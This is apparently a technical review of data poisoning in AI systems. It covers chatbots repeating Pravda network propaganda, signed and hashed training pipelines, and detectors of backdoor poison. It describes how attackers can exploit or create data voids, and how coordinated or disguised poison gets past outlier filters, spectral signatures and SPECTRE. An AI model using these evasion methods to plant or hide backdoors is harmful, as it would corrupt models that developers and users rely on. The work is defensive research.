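In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories 33.55 percent of the time and gave no real answer 18.22 percent of the time.

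In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. In April 2025 they tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. They ran each prompt four times in each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 (8 percent), and only four of those used the links to support the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

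They argue that the cause is usually a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from the team's own prompts about details found only in Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about broad, widely debunked claims cited the sites. The team had expected successful grooming to show up across all types of prompt.

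This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely encounter the network's claims, at least in these four chatbots, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. A planted page has to outrank the clean pages on its topic, so retrieval poisoning should work best where clean pages are missing. An attacker could look for such gaps, called data voids, or create them by inventing a story in great detail. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially, and Lawfare describes false stories that reach chatbots after spreading through many fringe sites. The study tested only 13 prompts on a single day, and its authors call it preliminary.

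### Telling retrieval from training

A chatbot might repeat a Pravda story because it has just found the page in a search or because it learned the story in training. Blocking the website from search results only helps in the first case.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for evidence of training effects. The researchers found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. To see whether such material ends up in a model, they gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine from the Russian broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had saved that story at least 17 times.

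The researchers couldn't run this test properly for Pravda, because most of the network's pages appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Their announcement that propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore based on other sources. Material in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach a model. The archive had saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the pages they tested. Most pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese-linked operation, were empty in the archive because their text appeared only after a browser ran a script.

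DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a large model, but those documents taught models to write gibberish after a trigger. In experiments that offer a closer comparison, Graf and colleagues planted praise for a company, and later fine-tuning removed much of the effect. A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't show that it will present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them.

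Outsiders usually see only a commercial chatbot's answer and a list of links. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the claim was retrieved, but Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. If there is no link, the claim could come from training, come from a page that the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite, or be fabricated. The developer could distinguish these possibilities by asking the same question with search switched off, and again with the suspect pages removed from the results. Outsiders would need the same controls, or at least a record of what the system retrieved for each answer.

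## What hashes and signatures prove about a dataset

A record of the data a system retrieved or trained on helps an investigator only if nobody can change it without being detected. Hashes and digital signatures provide that protection. Dahme combines them in a signed training pipeline, proposed as a defence against attacks like the one with the relabelled trucks.

### A hash tree over four recordings

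A single hash of the whole dataset would already reveal any change to it. Dahme uses a Merkle tree, which also produces one hash for the whole dataset but lets people check one recording at a time. For each recording $i$, a program computes

$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}\left(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}}\right)$$

where $\text{id}_i$ is the clip's identifier, $y_i$ is its label, $h_i^{\text{wav}}$ and $h_i^{\text{feat}}$ are the hashes of the sound file and its spectrogram, and $\|$ means joining them end to end. The result is called a leaf. The program then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left.

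SHA-256 hashes have 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses two-digit numbers for simplicity. The hash of a pair is the last two digits of (3 × left number + 7 × right number). An attacker changes the label of clip 3 from "truck" to "car", which changes its leaf hash from 40 to 93.

| Hash | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 (car) | 12 | 12 |
| Leaf 2 (tram) | 25 | 25 |
| Leaf 3 (truck, relabelled car) | 40 | 93 |
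| Leaf 4 (car) | 71 | 71 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 together | 11 | 11 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 together | 17 | 76 |
| Root | 52 | 65 |

Before training, the developer's software recomputes the root from the files. It gets 65 instead of the recorded 52 and stops. With the toy rule, the attacker could hide the change by also altering clip 4 until its leaf became 34, which would bring the root back to 52. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

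*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, puts one byte in front of each leaf of the hash tree and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a leaf. Dahme's formula omits these bytes, and anyone who builds the pipeline should add them.

### Checking one recording

Suppose an auditor has the root and one disputed clip but may not see the other, private recordings. To check clip 3 in the original toy dataset, the auditor needs only two more hashes, leaf 4 (71) and the hash of leaves 1 and 2 (11). Combining clip 3's hash (40) with 71 gives 17, and combining 11 with 17 gives 52, the recorded root. The two extra hashes are called an inclusion proof.

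The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of recordings that the tree can hold. For Dahme's 9,600 recordings, it needs at most

$$\lceil \log_2 9600\rceil = 14 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 14 \times 32 = 448 \text{ bytes}$$

For the 408 million pictures of LAION-400M, the proof would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

A developer who has the whole dataset doesn't need inclusion proofs. A plain list of 9,600 hashes takes about 307 kilobytes, reveals every change and identifies the changed recording. The tree therefore adds little for a dataset this small unless outsiders have to check individual recordings.

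### A signature at each stage

An intruder who can change both the dataset and the stored root can replace the root with one that matches the changed data. Signing the root prevents this. Under the *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, the signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can compute a new root but can't sign it.

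Dahme lists six stages at which an attacker could interfere: the raw recordings, the label file, the list of spectrograms, the program that makes the spectrograms, the split into training and test sets, and the trained model. In the proposed pipeline, each stage signs its output, and the next stage checks the signature before using that output. A single signature at the end would not reveal changes an intruder made earlier. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing as early as possible for the same reason. If a company signs a model only at publication, an insider could alter it between training and signing.

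To connect the stages, each signed record should also include the hash of the data that went into that stage. Otherwise someone could substitute last year's label file, which also has a valid signature. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) represents these connections as a graph. An investigator can use it to trace a finished model back to its datasets, software and earlier models, or to trace a bad dataset forward to the models that used it.

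Dahme's design has a gap because it builds the hash tree after the spectrograms are made. If an intruder has altered the program that makes them, the altered spectrograms go into the tree and their hashes match. If the developer signed the program before it was altered, checking the signature would reveal the change. The developer could also recompute some spectrograms from the signed recordings on another machine and compare the results.

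### A public log

A dataset's owner could sign one root today and a different one next month, then claim that the second was the only one. To prevent this, Dahme suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them. Laurie and colleagues designed such logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and a short list of hashes can prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

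Dahme mentions a Certificate Transparency log, a git repository or a blockchain as possible places to publish a dataset root. Existing certificate logs would not accept a bare root, because they take only certificates that trace back to an authority they accept. The dataset's owner would need a separate log of the same design. A git repository is weaker because whoever controls it can rewrite its history, although anyone with an older copy could notice.

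A log doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad entry. Laurie and colleagues expect the people affected to watch the log and act when they see something wrong. They also warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different users, so users have to trust the operator.

### Why the pipeline uses ML-DSA

Widely used signature schemes such as Ed25519 and ECDSA depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. No such computer is known to exist yet, but Dahme argues that training records may have to remain trustworthy for a decade or more. The pipeline therefore uses ML-DSA-65, one of three versions of a scheme that NIST standardised in August 2024. ML-DSA depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe that quantum computers can't solve it efficiently either. The pipeline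 can keep SHA-256, which a quantum computer would weaken but still need about $2^{128}$ steps to break.

Once quantum computers arrive, an attacker could forge signatures using only a public key that people still trust, as Connolly (2026) explains in *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*, a draft for internet engineers. Dahme calls the danger "harvest-now, forge-later", meaning that the attacker saves signed records today and forges false ones later, but saving old records adds little. The name imitates a danger for encryption, where someone can record a secret message now and decrypt it later, whatever the recipient has done in the meantime. The owner of a signed dataset, by contrast, can prevent forgeries by withdrawing the old key in time and signing the dataset again, and a root published years earlier in a log would contradict a forged one. ML-DSA is a sensible choice for records that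 have to last, but much less urgent for a dataset that a developer will use this year and then discard.

ML-DSA signatures are large, which is another reason to sign only a root. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Six signatures, one per stage, take about 20 kilobytes, whereas signing all 9,600 recordings separately would take about 32 megabytes. Signing every picture in LAION-400M would take 1.35 terabytes. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a similar saving for websites, made by signing views of a log and adding an inclusion proof for each certificate.

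### Unchanged, approved and true

Suppose a labelling company signs a record stating that a clip contains a car. Someone who checks the signature might want to know whether the clip and label have changed since the company signed them, whether the company really approved them, and whether the clip does contain a car.

A valid signature proves that the data hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. NIST notes that linking the key to a particular person or company takes separate evidence. A signature doesn't prove that the data is labelled correctly. If a clip contains a truck but its label names another vehicle, the hashes still match, the signatures are still valid and the log still contains the correct root hash.

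The Coalition for Secure AI describes a signature as a way to attach a named party to a claim. A company can sign a file's hash, an account of how it made the file or a score on a test, and each user decides whether to believe that company. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature is evidence of who made it, and users can stop trusting that company. This gives companies an incentive to be careful, but someone still has to discover the error by other means.

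### Five attackers

The table shows how the pipeline performs against several kinds of attacker, assuming that the developer actually checks every signature.

| Attacker | Tree and signatures | With a public log as well |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder who edits stored data after signing | Detected | Detected |
| Download host that alters files | Detected | Detected |
| Download host that supplies an old signed version | Missed | Detected if the user looks up the latest entry |
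| Dishonest labeller | Missed | Missed |
| Author of a poisoned web page | Missed | Missed |
| Holder of a stolen signing key | Missed | Detected if the owner watches the log |

An intruder with access to the storage can't edit, add or remove a recording without changing the root hash. But the developer has to get the public key from somewhere the intruder can't reach, and should check the files immediately before loading them, because the intruder could alter them between the check and the loading.

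The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hostile distributor altering a model. The same should hold for datasets, as long as users verify what they download. The distributor can still supply an old version with a valid signature, perhaps one containing poison that the owner has since removed.

A dishonest labeller is a more serious problem for Dahme's proposal, because the preprint's threat model includes a "compromised annotation vendor". The vendor can relabel 48 trucks as cars before the first signature and then sign the result, and every later stage will preserve the wrong labels. Dahme describes the pipeline as removing the trust that the attacks exploited, and lists signed files as a control that detects changed labels. Both statements are true only of changes made after signing.

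To catch the vendor, the developer needs an independent check of the labels. If another company relabelled 100 of the 9,600 clips at random, the sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the 48 altered ones. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take about 580 clips, and the check would also find honest mistakes. Signatures are useful afterwards because they show which vendor approved each batch, and therefore which other labels to distrust.

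Hashes don't protect against a web page that was poisoned before it was crawled, because the crawler hashes the poison along with everything else. In their joint guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom acknowledge that crawled data has no trusted original to hash. They suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with only one website, but it would also discard most material that appears in only one place, and an attacker who runs many websites could publish the same pair on all of them.

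Someone who steals a signing key can produce signatures that pass every check. If users accept only roots that appear in the public log, the key's owner can notice an entry they didn't make. The Coalition for Secure AI also describes short-lived certificates, such as those issued by the signing service Sigstore, which give a thief less time to use a stolen key.

### Signed models

Companies have made more progress signing finished models than signing datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing program in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). The program lists the hash of every file in a model in a signature file and signs the whole list once. Several processors can compute the hashes at once, and users can check only the files they need.

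The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format can cover datasets as well as models. However, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that they were still working on a way to record where training data came from. *Sentry* (2025) proposes a system that authenticates both datasets and models.

According to Google (2025), which helped develop the model-signing program, users can verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data would pass this check, because it hasn't changed since its developers created it. Model signing protects against someone who alters a published model and passes it off as the original, but not against someone who signs an altered copy and publishes it under their own name.

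NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose editors include an NVIDIA employee, calls NGC the first major model hub to sign models at scale. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, names Google's Kaggle as another adopter.

A signature protects only the users who check it. In *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA explains that its NIM software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, short values that reveal damaged files. Checking the signature is a separate step that requires the user to install another program. Many users presumably skip it, as they do the optional hash checks for image datasets.

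### Records of where training data came from

Even unsigned records of training data are uncommon. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The metadata listed a training dataset for only 136,890 models (7.1 percent), and listed the model they were built from for 29.6 percent. An investigator who found poison in a dataset could therefore identify only a fraction of the affected models from this metadata.

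The figure may exaggerate the problem, because it includes a huge number of models that hardly anyone uses. Only 7.7 percent had received even one "like", and popular models may well have better records. On the other hand, the reliability of a dataset tag depends on the person who typed it.

### Content credentials for pictures and sound

Content credentials, which follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), can document a picture or recording before it enters a dataset. A camera or editing program attaches signed information about who made the file and how they edited it, and the signature links this information to the file's content. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend credentials for tracking where data came from, but caution that credentials can't establish whether the content is true.

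Credentials are often lost or invalidated before a file reaches a dataset. When a website resizes a picture or converts a recording to another format, it makes a new file. Unless its software copies the credentials and signs the new version, the credentials disappear or no longer match. Most of the Conceptual Captions 3M pictures that Carlini and colleagues found still online had changed in this kind of way, so any credential tied to the original bytes would have failed. Dataset tools usually resize pictures too, so a developer has to check credentials before that step.

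A missing credential is weak evidence of tampering. An attacker can remove credentials on purpose, but most honest pictures and recordings probably lack them too, so a developer who rejected every file without one would lose those as well. A valid credential doesn't rule out poisoning, because an artist could run a picture through Nightshade and then sign the result. A credential might also show which phone made a recording, but it doesn't protect against a transcriber adding the wrong label later.

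### What signing costs

Dahme doesn't report how much computing time or storage the pipeline needs. The full tree for 9,600 recordings would take about 614 kilobytes, and the six signatures would add about 20 kilobytes. Hashing LAION-400M's 11 terabytes of pictures at an assumed one gigabyte per second would take about three hours, and several machines could share the work. Connolly describes making keys as very fast and checking signatures as computationally straightforward, while signing takes a few attempts on average.

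Staff time and lost data are probably the larger burdens. Someone has to protect the keys, replace them when they leak, maintain the log and investigate failures. A strict check also rejects files with harmless changes. These burdens are smaller for a company that keeps its own copies of the data, because its files shouldn't change unless somebody changes them on purpose.

### Official guidance

The joint guidance resembles Dahme's pipeline in many ways. The agencies recommend hashing data in storage and in transit, signing the original version with a quantum-resistant scheme, having anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and keeping an append-only record of changes. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. A permanently cropped or resized image should be saved as a new entry, with the change documented.

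The agencies offer less guidance on data that was bad from the start. They want dataset compilers to certify, as far as they can, that their data contained no malicious material when it was published. They admit that it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and advise organisations that can't examine crawled data carefully to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust.

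The agencies suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. That should help against Nightshade, but it looks doubtful for backdoors, because extra clean text did little to stop the rare triggers that Souly and colleagues tested.

The agencies also suggest that sudden, dramatic changes in performance are a sign of an attack and gradual ones are a sign of ordinary changes in the input data, but a well-made backdoor causes neither kind of change.

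### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some developers to deal with poisoning. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish newspaper, summarises the two relevant provisions. Article 10 requires sound data governance, including checks on where data came from and how the developer collected it. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products.

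The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 if their use makes them high-risk, as in hiring, and until August 2, 2028 if they are built into regulated products. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures. A developer could use them to document where data came from and to show that nobody altered it, but would need other methods to deal with poison already in the data when it arrived.

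## Detectors that look for a poisoned cluster

A developer has to examine the examples themselves to find poison that was in the data before it was signed. Comparing raw files rarely exposes a backdoor, because a small mark on a photograph is minor compared with the other differences between photographs. Comparing embeddings works better, because a network trained on poisoned data learns to use the mark and often gives marked pictures embeddings that lie apart from those of clean pictures with the same label. Several well-known detectors search for this separate cluster.

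### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In one of their examples, the attacker changes one pixel to grey in photographs of aeroplanes and adds them to the class of birds. A network trained on this data recognises ordinary aeroplanes but tends to call an aeroplane with the grey pixel a bird. The detector works as follows:

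1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the $n$ examples with one label and compute an embedding $r_i$ for each from one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the class's average embedding $\bar r$ from each of them.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
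6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The developer doesn't know which class contains the poison, so they have to remove pictures from every class. A developer who allows for 250 poisoned pictures removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so even with perfect scores the developer also removes at least 3,500 clean pictures (7 percent).

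### Why the poison stretches the class

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that the clean embeddings in a class have variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction. Poisoned examples make up a share $e$ of the class and have the same variance, but their mean lies a distance $d$ away in that direction. If the clean mean is at 0, the mean of the whole class is at $ed$. Measured from there, the average squared distance is $\sigma^2+(ed)^2$ for the clean examples and $\sigma^2+((1-e)d)^2$ for the poisoned ones. Weighting the two by their shares gives the variance of the whole class:

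$$(1-e)\big(\sigma^2+e^2d^2\big)+e\big(\sigma^2+(1-e)^2d^2\big)=\sigma^2+e(1-e)d^2$$

The poison therefore adds $e(1-e)d^2$ to the variance in its own direction and nothing at right angles to it. The table shows the results for a clean variance of 1 and a distance of 10, in a class of one million pictures.

| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned pictures | Added variance | Total variance in that direction |
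|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

In the first case, the poison's direction has nearly six times the variance of any other, so step 4 finds it. In the second, the poisoned pictures are just as far from the clean ones and would be easy to spot along the right direction, but the detector can't find that direction. Real classes never vary equally in all directions, so some harmless difference, such as light and dark backgrounds, will easily have a variance above 1.01.

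Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

$$d^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

At a share of 5 percent, this requires a distance of about 11, so the first example falls just short of the guarantee. The method may still work there, because the proof is not designed to find the smallest sufficient distance. At 0.01 percent, the guarantee requires a distance of about 245.

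The share $e$ is measured within one class, so an attacker who targets a large class is harder to catch. Dahme's 48 relabelled trucks would have made up about 0.8 percent of the training clips labelled as cars, but almost a fifth if they had been added to a class of 200 clips.

### Results on ordinary backdoors

Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the derivation. When Tran and colleagues added the marked aeroplanes to the birds, the largest singular value, which measures the spread in the direction of greatest variation, rose by 35 percent, and the second largest rose by 8 percent. The method didn't work on raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger.

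The main results include eight attacks, each using 250 poisoned pictures, about 0.5 percent of the training data. The backdoors worked on 74.2 to 99.8 percent of test pictures. The detector removed all the poison in four cases and 77 percent in the worst case. After retraining, each attack's success rate was within one percentage point of its rate on a network trained without poison.

The detector missed the most poisoned pictures when the backdoor was weak. It missed 57 for the attack with a success rate of 74.2 percent, 24 for one with a rate of 83.3 percent, and none for those above 97 percent. When a network relies heavily on a trigger, the trigger has a large effect on the embedding, which makes $d$ large. An attacker who wants to avoid detection might therefore have to accept a less reliable backdoor.

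### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering also starts with the embeddings of one class, but divides them into two groups instead of looking for a direction. It first compresses each embedding to 10 or 15 numbers. The k-means algorithm then assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

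K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the developer needs a further test. One option is the silhouette score, which for example $i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is its average distance to its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the other. The average over a class is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart. In the original experiments, reported in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two scored 0.10 and 0.09. The test did badly on other attacks. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it missed more than half of them.

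A slower test worked better in the original experiments. The developer trains a new network without one of the groups, then uses it to classify that group. If the group consists of aeroplanes labelled as birds, the new network will mostly classify them as aeroplanes.

SPECTRE (2021) handles cases where harmless variation hides the poison. Suppose light and dark backgrounds give the clean bird pictures a variance of 9 in one direction, while the poison raises the variance in another from 1 to 5.75. Spectral signatures would pick the background direction and remove the wrong pictures. SPECTRE first rescales the embeddings so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, which makes the poison stand out.

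The developer doesn't know which data is clean, and rescaling by the variance of the whole class would also reduce the variance in the poison's direction to 1, so the poison would no longer stand out. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean variance with a robust method, which a small number of extreme examples can't distort much. It then scores examples by a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) that considers every direction with unusually high variance, not just the one with the highest, which helps if the poison forms several groups.

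SPECTRE's results have been uneven across datasets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on a backdoor planted while a large dataset was being condensed into a small artificial one. SPECTRE was good at separating poisoned data from clean data on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent on another image dataset, even though the researchers specified which class to search.

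Clean-label poison can be hard for these methods to detect even if its designer isn't trying to evade them. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned pictures had correct labels and no visible trigger. The poisoned class contained 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and spectral signatures flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged pictures were poisoned. Choosing 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned pictures, so the poison must have been closer to the class average than many clean pictures were.

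### Outlier filters and coordinated poison

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied simpler filters and an attacker who wants to make a classifier worse overall. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and how the defender would train, but could only add examples, in a number equal to at most 3 percent of the clean data.

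The defender removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class. The researchers tried five ways to choose them:

- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from the centre, measured only along the line between the two classes
- the error of a model trained on all the data
- distance from the few directions that account for most of the data's variation
- distance to the fifth-nearest example

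The researchers designed the poison to pass all of the filters, so the attacker didn't have to know which one the defender would choose. On a set of 4,137 emails, about 124 poisoned ones raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 percent. On 25,000 film reviews, 750 poisoned ones raised the error in judging whether a review was positive from 12 to 29 percent. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters. They adapted one to stay within the distance limits but didn't coordinate the poison, and it never raised the spam classifier's error above 10 percent.

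The filters assumed that harmful examples would look unusual individually. That is reasonable for accidents such as typing errors, which happen independently, but an attacker can coordinate the poison so that each example makes the others look normal. Coordinating the poison does little to limit the damage. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the kind of two-class models they studied, an attacker limited to two distinct examples and copies of them can do as much damage as one who uses many different examples.

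The filters limited the damage even when they didn't catch the poison. With 1 percent poison (18 pictures), the error in telling dogs from fish rose from 1 to 5 percent. It would have reached 8 percent without the second filter. The attack had almost no effect on telling handwritten ones from sevens. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no attack could do much damage to that dataset at such low poison rates if the defender used the first two filters. The two classes are so different that poison within the permitted distance can't shift the boundary far. Simple filters can therefore protect a simple task, but spam filtering, where attackers have an obvious motive, was among the most vulnerable tasks.

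### An attacker who trains the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, targeted detectors that use embeddings. Their attacker trains the network, as a hired contractor might, and so has much more power. The attacker put a white square on 5 percent of the training pictures and relabelled them. During training, a second network classified embeddings as poisoned or clean, and the attacker penalised the main network whenever the second network was right.

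The table gives the range over two types of network and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The Rand index compares the two groups from activation clustering with the true division into clean and poisoned pictures. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training designed to evade |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of spectral signatures | 97.6–99.4% | 31.5–53.1% |
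| Attack success after removal and retraining | 0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
| Rand index for activation clustering | 0.979–0.998 | 0.001–0.642 |
| Attack success after removing the worse cluster | 0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

Spectral signatures caught 31.5 to 53.1 percent of the poison, but removing the same number of pictures at random would have caught about as much on CIFAR-10 and considerably more on traffic signs. The attacker used so much poison (2,241 pictures in one CIFAR-10 class and 1,844 in one class of traffic signs) that the detector removed about 47 percent of the first class and 69 percent of the second. Random removal would have caught those same shares of the poison.

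The experiment disproved the assumption that a network must give poisoned and clean pictures different embeddings to treat them differently. The attack required control of training and 30 more passes through the data.

This control matters because the disguise was in the network, while the pictures had the same white squares as before. A developer who received both could train a new network on the pictures and use it for the search, which would presumably work as well as it did after ordinary training. The attack is therefore a serious problem for people who rely on a supplier's network to check the supplier's data, but it is much less relevant to a developer who scrapes data from the web and trains on it in-house.

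### An attacker who supplies only data

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* whether poisoned data alone could have the same effect. Their attacker alters a small part of the training set, and the victim trains a network from scratch. The attacker knows that the detectors rely on poison forming a separate cluster, but doesn't need access to the victim's network.

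The study compared six earlier attacks with two of its own. One used a faint pattern across the whole picture, and the other used small patches. Each attack included 150 pictures with the attacker's false label. SCAn, the fourth detector in the table, tests statistically whether a class looks like a mixture of two groups.

| Detector | Recall, six earlier attacks | Recall, faint pattern | Recall, patches | False positive rate | Success after retraining (faint pattern, patches) |
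|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 4.2–4.5% | 62.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0–7.1% | 76.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0–4.9% | 78.2%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.2–0.5% | 69.0%, 94.8% |

SPECTRE's results on the earlier attacks were nearly perfect, even on two in which the trigger differs from picture to picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists such triggers among those that can avoid forming a strong cluster. Activation clustering did miss most of the poison, catching none from one attack and 30.6 percent from the other, but SPECTRE caught almost all of it. Tests on published attacks alone would have given good reason to trust SPECTRE.

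Poisoned pictures form a cluster because the trigger is usually the easiest way for a network to fit them. The network learns a separate rule based on the trigger alone and gives the trigger a strong signal. The new attacks added pictures that made this shortcut unreliable, so the network also had to use the rest of each picture. The embeddings of the poisoned pictures then overlapped with those of the clean ones.

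The disguise had a drawback, and the next table shows how the faint-pattern attack changed as the attacker added more disguising pictures to the 150 falsely labelled ones.

| Disguising pictures | Attack success without a defence | Recall of SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
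| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Adding 150 disguising pictures doubled the number the attacker had to control to 300, or about 0.6 percent of the training data, and lowered attack success by 12.5 points. But after SPECTRE had cleaned the data, the disguised attack succeeded 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for the undisguised version. The patch attack lost almost no reliability, but it required 450 pictures in total, and its patches were easier for a person to see.

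The attacker also had to limit the amount of poison. When the attacker raised the number of falsely labelled pictures to 1,000 and increased the disguising pictures in proportion, the detectors began to work again. This fits the variance formula, since a larger poisoned share of the class adds more variance even if the distance is small.

Qi and colleagues show that poison doesn't have to form a cluster that existing detectors can find, but their poisoned pictures still differed somewhat from the clean ones. The difference appeared when the researchers used their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary between the two groups. A defender lacks that knowledge, but a better detector might still be able to use the difference. The researchers leave open whether an attacker who controls only data could eliminate the difference.

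### Detectors built in response

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering image-text data, describes a detector called ASSET that uses optimisation to drive clean and poisoned data apart. ASSET doesn't rely on the separation that ordinary training happens to produce, a reliance that Qi and colleagues exploited. It also works out how many examples to remove, whereas spectral signatures requires the developer to guess the amount of poison. It still depends on the two kinds of data responding differently to the optimisation, and an informed attacker would try to make them respond alike.

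*TED-LaST* (2025) uses the pattern of neighbours around each example as well as distances. Its developers tested it on published adaptive attacks and on stronger ones that they designed themselves. They report precision (the share of flagged examples that really are malicious) above 90 percent and an F1 score above 85 percent in every case. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

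A detector with an F1 score of 85 percent can have recall as low as 74 percent if its precision is perfect. Precision would also be lower on data where malicious examples are rarer than in the test.

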